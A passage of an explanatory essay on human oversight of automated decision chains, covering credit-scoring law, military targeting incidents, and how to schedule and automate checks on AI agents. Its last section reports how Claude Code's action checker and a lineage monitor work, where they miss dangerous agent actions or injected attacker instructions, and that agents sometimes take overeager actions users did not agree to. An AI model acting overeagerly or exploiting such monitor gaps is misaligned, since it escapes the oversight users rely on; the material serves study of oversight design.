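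CK won in an Austrian court in October 2019, but the agency disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. She went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert proposed that the agency disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed giving CK a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

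In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person subject to an automated credit assessment has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

A complete log of a chain is therefore not an explanation. It may help an auditor, but an applicant would have trouble finding the step that went wrong. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data about her would have changed the result. In the invented loan case, an applicant who earned €36,000 would have realised something was wrong if a letter had said that a counted income of €32,000 would have been enough.

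An explanation like this lets the applicant check the decision against facts that the clerk's file may not contain. But it comes after the refusal and helps only if it is true. CK had good reason to doubt hers, because the agency had sent her a good rating, which did not fit the refusal. The judges held that if the Austrian court found that this rating differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency must explain the difference.

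The CJEU also limited the use of trade secrets to withhold information. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally excluded trade secrets from disclosure. This procedure lets an independent body compare the explanation with the real calculation, but it depends on customers persisting. More than five years passed between CK's first victory and the CJEU's ruling.

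### Changes in Germany, the EU and the UK

The SCHUFA ruling cast doubt on section 31 of Germany's data protection act. The section regulates the use of scores but not their production, so it may not authorise agencies to produce them automatically. The CJEU returned the case to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law permitted SCHUFA's scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. In February 2024 the German government proposed a new section 37a that would cover the production of scores and ban agencies from using certain data, including home addresses and information from social networks. Parliament did not pass the bill before the early election of February 2025.

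In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a broader change as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It would replace the right in Article 22 with a list of three grounds on which organisations may make automated decisions. Businesses supported this change in a paper published by the Czech industry confederation, SP ČR (2026). In *The Digital Omnibus*, the digital rights campaign group EDRi welcomed its absence from an early compromise draft by EU governments.

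Later drafts kept the prohibition but loosened one exception. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, clarifies that a company could treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract without showing that only a machine could take it. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) kept this clarification and added that a company should use the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods.

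Lenders would then find it easier to justify fully automated refusals, and would have less reason to employ a clerk just to sign them. If the clerk was signing everything anyway, applicants might lose little, as long as they could still get a real review afterwards. Applicants would lose more at a bank where staff had been reading the files.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had adopted its own position. Until the two agree on a text, companies have to follow the existing Article 22.

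The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

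The test makes it harder for a lender to avoid the rules by adding a clerk who approves every decision without reviewing it. But the UK also relaxed its rules on automated decisions, so lenders may generally automate significant decisions if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

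The UK test depends on whether a person was involved in taking the decision, so it may not resolve the dispute between an agency and a lender as directly as the SCHUFA ruling does. British courts may consider that ruling but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a machine made the decision, so adding a clerk to an automated process does not remove the duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to respond to a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low or that the refusal followed internal policy.

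The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

US law treats the lender as the decision-maker where the CJEU might treat the agency as one. Both approaches are meant to prevent the gap that OQ faced. US law gives the applicant a single company to ask and requires that company to pass on some information about the score, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

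Even a specific reason for refusing credit may not reveal the cause. One of Regulation B's sample reasons, "temporary or irregular employment", would have pointed the applicant in the invented loan example to the label. Another, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", describes the last step accurately, but the applicant would not have learned from it that the lender had left out €6,000.

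In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the attorney general of Massachusetts about its automated underwriting. According to the attorney general, a model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and a separate rule automatically refused non-citizens without permanent residence. The company also allegedly sent inaccurate refusal notices. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

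Someone reviewing a single Earnest application might have thought the college's default rate was relevant. The alleged disadvantage would show up only when someone compared results across groups of applicants. The settlement therefore requires the company to test its models for unfair lending and maintain internal controls over their use, measures that reviewing applications one at a time could not replace.

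### The EU's requirement for human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

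Article 14 also requires that systems enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is sensible, but the trial of doctors trained in AI in Pakistan suggested that awareness may not be enough. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

These requirements may not apply to the early steps in a chain. The Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A program that only copies figures from payslips might be exempt, even though every later calculation would depend on those figures.

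The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the Council promised to approve Parliament's position if it matched the agreed text. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

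### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) questions whether requirements like these work. Green examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Others went further, including a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on facial recognition.

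Green finds two flaws in these policies. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking the policies require. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to a human safeguard that doesn't work. Agencies and software suppliers can then shift the blame for harm onto low-level staff.

Green would require a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public reviewed and approved the justification. An algorithm that violates basic rights or is badly suited to the decision would fail this test, whatever human review the agency promised.

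The grading of British school exams in 2020 shows why approval beforehand could help. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that based grades partly on schools' past results. The EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that an external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Someone who checked each grade against the formula could have found every one correct. But that check would not have settled whether a school's history should affect an individual student's grade, which officials needed to decide before using the formula.

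One reply to Green is that people in automated processes do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe other roles, such as justifying a decision to the person affected and treating that person with dignity. An applicant may value a conversation with a loan officer even if the officer is no more accurate than the software. This is a fair objection to judging oversight by accuracy alone, but it does little to justify using clerks who can neither explain nor change a refusal.

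In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) shares many of Green's doubts but concludes that overseers need better institutions around them. Democracies expect officials to fail sometimes, so they limit officials' terms, make some decisions collectively and let courts review decisions. Laux would apply similar principles to the people who oversee AI.

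Newer evidence also suggests that Green's first criticism is too broad as a claim about human review in general. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists supported by AI found more cancers with far fewer readings. But this doesn't refute Green's proposal, because an agency would need evidence from that kind of trial to justify its plan.

Prior approval is also limited, because an agency can justify only the system it foresees. A public hearing might have overlooked seasonal work, just as the invented lender did. An agency would also need to check results after it started using the algorithm, especially if the data or software changed. Green's proposal concerns governments, so applying it to private lenders would require a regulator or some other body to take the public's place.

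The EDPS recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations presume that the decision is automated and provide effective oversight. Organisations could adopt this precaution without waiting for legislation. The EDPS does not present it as an interpretation of the law, but it resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA. A lender that followed it could not treat having a clerk as proof that a person was in control.

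### Where the blame goes

Long chains of steps also make it hard to decide who is responsible for a wrong refusal. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. The same difficulty arises when a data supplier, an agency, a lender and a clerk each do part of the work on a credit decision.

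Thompson argues that people remain responsible for their own contributions, allowing for what they could reasonably have known and whether they could have acted differently. Thompson rejects blaming whoever is at the top, because this ignores what that person could know or control, and blaming the whole organisation, because this can let every individual escape responsibility. In a later article, Thompson adds that people can be responsible for the design of a decision process. At a lender, these people would include the managers who chose the cut-off and decided that nobody would review the whole application.

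When an automated system fails, the person closest to the failure may be blamed despite having had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

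Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but an indicator in the control room suggested that it was closed, because the indicator showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, though the operators had acted partly on misleading information. The loan officer who sees a total without its history is in a similar position.

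People near a failure are sometimes partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez deserved some of the blame for not watching the road, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself.

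A law that requires a clerk to sign every refusal mainly identifies someone to blame if the clerk can't see how the credit score was calculated and can't change the cut-off. The name on each letter can still make the problem of many hands look solved. The CJEU instead placed the duty to explain a score on the agency that calculated it.

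## Investigations of military targeting

A commander can't undo a strike on the wrong building the way a lender can reverse a wrongly refused loan. Commanders also seldom gather the evidence for a strike themselves. Analysts and software have usually settled what the target is, where it is and how many civilians are nearby before the commander receives a request to approve the strike.

Outsiders can study these decisions only as far as governments allow. Official inquiries describe the Patriot missile incidents of 2003 in some detail. The Israeli military disputes the main press account of its Lavender system, and the Pentagon has not published its findings on the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

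### From intelligence to a strike

Armed forces name the steps differently, but most planned strikes go through something like this:

| Step | What people have to establish | What software can now do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather intelligence | What is at a place, or who a person is | Combine images, radar tracks and reports, and mark objects in images |
| 2. Nominate a target | Whether it is worth attacking | Suggest or rank possible targets |
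| 3. Check it | Whether the intelligence is right and an attack is lawful | Search databases, including lists of protected sites such as schools |
| 4. Estimate civilian harm | How many civilians an attack might kill | Model the blast and the number of people nearby |
| 5. Approve the strike | Whether to attack | Assemble the file and suggest a weapon |
| 6. Assess the result | What the strike hit and whom it harmed | Compare images from before and after |

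Several of these safeguards may depend on the same record and so fail together. Suppose an old database entry wrongly lists a school as a barracks. If the list of protected sites draws on that database, a search at step three finds no problem. At step four the program counts soldiers instead of pupils, and at step five the commander sees a barracks with few civilians nearby.

The main American system for military targeting is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the system analyses data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and that it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the claim that advanced AI tools turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds".

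In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Probasco reports that an American army corps using Maven needed only about 20 people to match the targeting efficiency of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If the 20 people split these decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question the machine's recommendations. To do that, they need evidence from outside the chain of automated steps.

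### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies each object on the radar, and the crew can authorise a launch or let the system fire automatically.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

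The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed, and the battery lacked the codes for a second method of identification. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it was harder for the crew to compare their information with other units'.

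Engineers therefore introduced the fatal error when they wrote the classification rules, and the checks that might have exposed it were unavailable because equipment was missing. The crew could not tell from the screen that the aircraft was a Tornado, and their one useful option was to wait. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably then have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. Waiting would have been a hard choice, since a real missile would have kept coming towards them.

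On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that the radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently without intending to fire yet. But the system was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it could fire without any further human decision.

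In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic and said operators had learned to trust the software. That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Given those numbers, trusting a missile warning is much riskier than it sounds. If the computer mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would give about four false warnings and nine true ones, so nearly a third would be false. A crew that had trained mostly against simulated missiles would not expect so many false warnings. By contrast, the practice rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment at least included friendly planes.

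The task force recommended involving operators more and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible. Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the incidents, similarly argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that putting a person in charge of the launch does little good unless that person has the skill to recognise when the computer is wrong.

### Lavender

*'Lavender'*, published in April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, reports Abraham's interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza. According to the officers, the automated system Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

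The officers said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed widespread use of the system. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that rate, 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours.

If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The article does not establish how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The 90% accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how the staff decided who was a militant. If they relied on the same intercepted communications as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes. Who counted as a member also depended on the definition used, and changing the cut-off score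 changed how many people counted as targets.

Checking a target's sex could expose only one kind of error. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked civil defence workers and police whose communications resembled those of militants, and people who had received a militant's old phone. If the person was a man, the check would miss most of these mistakes.

Later steps could add further errors. Abraham reports that another system alerted the army when marked men entered their family homes, and that the army did not always confirm that the target was still there before bombing. To estimate civilian deaths, a program reduced the normal number of residents in proportion to how many people had left the area. If half the neighbourhood had left, it counted a house of ten people as five, even if all ten had stayed.

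The Israeli military gave a different account in a statement published by The Guardian, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts" and described the system discussed in the article as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack was lawful.

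What the analysts did matters more than whether Lavender is a "database" or an "AI system". The military's account and the officers' account are partly compatible, because the rules may have required an independent examination that some officers skipped under pressure. Six officers are too few to establish what happened across the whole army, and the written rules don't show whether people followed them. Records of review times and of how many targets reviewers rejected would be much better evidence.

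If the officers are right, a fatal error could occur when Lavender wrongly linked a person to an armed group, or later, when software placed that person in the wrong house or wrongly estimated who else was inside. An officer could in principle have examined the underlying intelligence, but not in 20 seconds. The military says analysts did examine it. If so, a wrongly marked person had a real chance of being removed from the list.

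### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while the Philadelphia Inquirer's March report gives at least 175 people killed.

The evidence of American responsibility is strong, though the administration has not accepted responsibility. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to have Tomahawks. President Trump suggested that Iran might have some, but *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* (The Business Standard) reports that no US official offered evidence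 for this.

Early reports identified outdated information as the cause. On 11 March, The New York Times reported preliminary findings of a military inquiry, citing officials who blamed a kind of human error common in war. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* reports the suspicion that officers at US Central Command generated the coordinates from outdated data. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that investigators had also identified reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause. It added that the school had been separated from a former Iranian facility, which would explain why an old record might not identify the site as a school.

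The Decoder reports that the military missed a note that one of its targets was a school. O'Connor, summarising several press reports, likewise lists ignored warnings among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on unnamed sources who blame people for the strike, and says early speculation about AI was wrong. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

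The role of language models is even less clear. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that, according to a US government legal brief, the Pentagon uses Grok in Project Maven against Iran. Neither statement shows that a language model helped select the school.

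"Human error" and "over-reliance on AI" can describe the same event. Someone may have failed to update a record, software may have copied the old entry into a list of targets, and an officer may have assumed that every site on the list had already been checked. Blaming only the officer who generated the coordinates could make that person a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Investigators would overlook whoever was supposed to keep the record current if they blamed only the software.

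The Pentagon's findings could show which description is right, but it had not released them by 26 November. KEYT reports that an outside general took over the inquiry and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version in April, which Central Command has held since. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections. According to an earlier Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible.

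A UN fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says that the mission cited the attack on the school. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the finding addresses the legality of the attack rather than how Maven worked.

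The fatal error therefore most likely entered in the target record, at the first or third step, but this conclusion rests on leaks. It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the site, who approved the strike, how long the approver had, what the file contained, who received the warnings, or whether anyone estimated the civilian harm from hitting a school rather than a military building.

The approver may have had no reason to doubt the file, but a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard found that the school had a website and had been visible online for years. A reviewer who searched a public map for the coordinates might have discovered the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target files with public maps automatically and refer mismatches to a person. This could help because errors in a military database don't carry over to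 public maps.

Time pressure may explain less about the strike on the school than the pace of the war suggests. The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that targets are legitimate. But the missiles hit the school in the opening hours of a war the US had chosen to start, so planners had probably selected many of the first day's targets beforehand, when they could have taken longer to check them.

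Reviewers could have checked each target perfectly without anyone judging the campaign as a whole. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days and said all were legitimate. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July the military had reportedly hit most of its target list, but Iran was still fighting in November.

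### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for a UN meeting, the US government said that no single level suits every situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. An operator might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then finds its own targets.

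The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It requires realistic testing, training and clear controls. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some human-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks are exempt from this senior review, and Patriot fits that description fairly well.

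The directive is poorly suited to Maven because it excludes systems that are not weapons, and software that recommends a target to an officer does not itself attack anything. A Tomahawk missile does attack, but an officer chooses its coordinates, which the directive would normally count as human selection. A strike could therefore comply with the directive even if the officer only copied the coordinates from an outdated entry. The directive is American policy, so it does not apply to Lavender, which is an Israeli system.

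The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever software they use. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with new staff to support commanders and investigate casualties. In 2025 the press reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the offices responsible for this work. Hudson argues that the US still lacks a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

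A pause would hurt the war effort, and an opponent could exploit it. But it would not have to stop every strike. After Minab, for instance, commanders could have suspended attacks on sites whose records were older than a certain date and continued the others.

### The case that software can reduce civilian harm

In May 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav military agency, that no database used for checking had the embassy's correct address, and that the review caught neither mistake. An intelligence officer had also raised doubts about the target before the attack. Better software might have prevented the strike by comparing the address with another source.

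People can also misread good, current images. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, including seven children, after operators watched the driver of a white car for hours and concluded that he was preparing an attack. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Software could help by detecting a child in the picture or listing innocent explanations for a driver's movements.

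The argument is reasonable, but the evidence that military software has done this is thin. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These results are old by AI standards, and current software may do much better. They also measure only object recognition, not civilian deaths or how well analysts performed with Maven's help.

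*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined civilian harm in Somalia, where the US tried out Maven early. It found that harm increased when the military introduced the software, and it found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. A companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), uses these findings to challenge advocates who say Maven makes targeting more accurate.

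The timing doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because in 2017 the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. A fairer test would compare strikes under the same rules, with and without the software. Still, the burden of proof is on those who say that AI protects civilians, and this record doesn't support their claim.

More accurate strikes could also kill more civilians in total. If software halved the deaths per strike but let a commander carry out three times as many strikes, total deaths would rise by 50%. Semafor similarly argues that automation could produce deadly errors at a much larger scale even if autonomous weapons proved safer overall.

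Developers could build software specifically to prevent harm. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir now emphasises civilian protection. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian casualties, told TIME that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Lewis thinks the greatest risk is failing to check the results of strikes, because a military that doesn't count the civilians it kills can't tell whether its software is reducing civilian deaths.

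## Designing human review of a chain and testing it

An organisation that wants people to control a chain has to decide where they check it, what to leave to software, what to show them and how much of their time to pay for. These choices affect one another, so a lender that reviews each refusal more thoroughly can review fewer of them in the same staff time. The organisation also has to test whether the arrangement works.

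### Where to check

Checking after every step interrupts people constantly, but if they check only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of when to check as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When a result was wrong, the participants usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

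Suppose the user knows that everything up to step i is right and will next check after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then:

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + the sum, for m from i + 1 to j, of q(m) × [D(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

C is the time the check takes. P is the probability that every step after i was correct, and V(j) is the shortest expected time for the work that remains after j. The sum covers the cases where something went wrong, and q(m) is the probability that the first mistake was at step m. In that case, the user spends D(m) finding the mistake, waits R(m) while the agent redoes steps m to j, and continues from the last good step, m − 1. The formula omits the time to explain the correction because that time doesn't affect the best schedule. V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j), and the calculation works backwards from the end of the task.

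In the published example, five steps succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Checking a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. When only the last step remains, the user spends one unit checking it. In 15% of cases it is wrong, so the user spends two more units inspecting and redoing it and then faces the same expected time again:

T = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + T), so T = 1.3 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.53

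The full calculation gives this schedule:

| Work starts at | Next check comes after |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | Step 2 |
| Step 2 | Step 3 |
| Step 3 | Step 5 |

If nothing goes wrong, the user checks twice, after steps 2 and 5. The middle row applies only if the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong. The first check comes early because the first two steps are the least reliable. With these numbers, the task should take 7.5 units on average if the first check comes after step 2, and 8.9 if it comes at the end.

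Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the scheduled checks. These checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Participants didn't try any other schedule, so the test can't show that the model does better than a simple rule such as checking every third step.

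The model also assumes that a user who checks a wrong result will notice the error. In the study of eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 tasks, and people in the approval experiments often caught a far smaller share of errors. The assumption matters because a user who misses errors looks efficient in this model. If the user notices only half the errors in the last step, the expected time falls from 1.53 units to 1.24, but 8% of finished tasks are wrong.

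The model accounts only for time, so it leaves out harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later versions could add money and risk, and require a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

### Checks based on stakes

Where to place a human check depends on how much harm an error causes as well as how often it occurs. Suppose an agent sends a €50,000 payment to the wrong account once in 1,000 times, an average loss of €50 per payment. A reviewer who catches half of these errors saves €25 per check, which would pay for several minutes of work. If the agent also misspells a name in one internal note out of ten, and each misspelling costs 50 cents to fix, catching half of the misspellings saves only 2.5 cents per note. A schedule based on error rates alone would put the check on the notes instead of the payments, because the notes contain errors more often.

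*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends concentrating attention before changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where an action affects someone other than the user. Of the 63 public documents in its audit, only six were clear about where checkpoints came, two about how to recover from a wrong action, and one about how an affected person could challenge it. Organisations may have controls they don't publish, but a customer choosing between agents would have trouble comparing their controls.

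Some users already choose their checks this way. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic customers for *Running auto mode in production*, an article on the company's website. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, lets the automated checker handle most work but verifies each command by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the checker approve messages to other people. These are promotional accounts, so they show that the approach is practical for some teams but not how many errors it prevents.

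The main objection is that a harmless-looking step can settle a serious decision, as the label "irregular" did for the loan. The lender could look for such steps by rerunning old applications with one intermediate result changed. If changing "irregular" to "permanent" turned many refusals into approvals, the label would be worth checking. This method measures how a step affects the outcome, but only for the changes somebody thinks to try.

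### What to leave to software

The simplest automated control is a fixed limit, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain commands. Vorwerck says engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. Unlike a human reviewer's judgment, a fixed limit isn't affected by fatigue or a persuasive explanation. But somebody has to anticipate the dangerous action, and an agent may find another command with the same effect.

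An automated checker can judge actions that nobody listed in advance. The one in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic found that those explanations could lead the checker to a bad decision. It also doesn't read what the agent's tools return, since a web page or file might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, it sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a file to delete or made it up.

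The checker works in two stages. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage reconsiders only those actions.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage prevents most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of overeager actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks for a proposed code change to be "cleaned up" has not necessarily agreed to have its history overwritten.

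If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and calls a person. An organisation with more at stake could instead send a person everything the quick filter flags. The reviewer would then see about 850 of every 10,000 ordinary actions, compared with 40 if they saw only what both stages blocked.

Neither stage is suited to finding a wrong refusal that results from a series of ordinary steps. The lineage monitor tested by Hossain and colleagues comes closer, because it tracks where data came from and compares the combined effect of a chain with the user's restrictions. Of 120 checkpoints where the next action would break those restrictions, it flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six.

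The researchers then let the monitor block actions as well as flag them. In 120 runs that contained an attack, one agent carried out an unauthorised action in 52 (43.3%) without the monitor and 6 (5.0%) with it. The agent completed 100 out of 120 legitimate tasks with the monitor, down from 104 without it. A second agent gave similar results. Both agents used small open models, and stronger agents may need a different test.

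The monitor depends on a complete record. When the researchers removed some records, it found only 64% of cumulative violations. It also blocked every action it couldn't assess, so the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77%.

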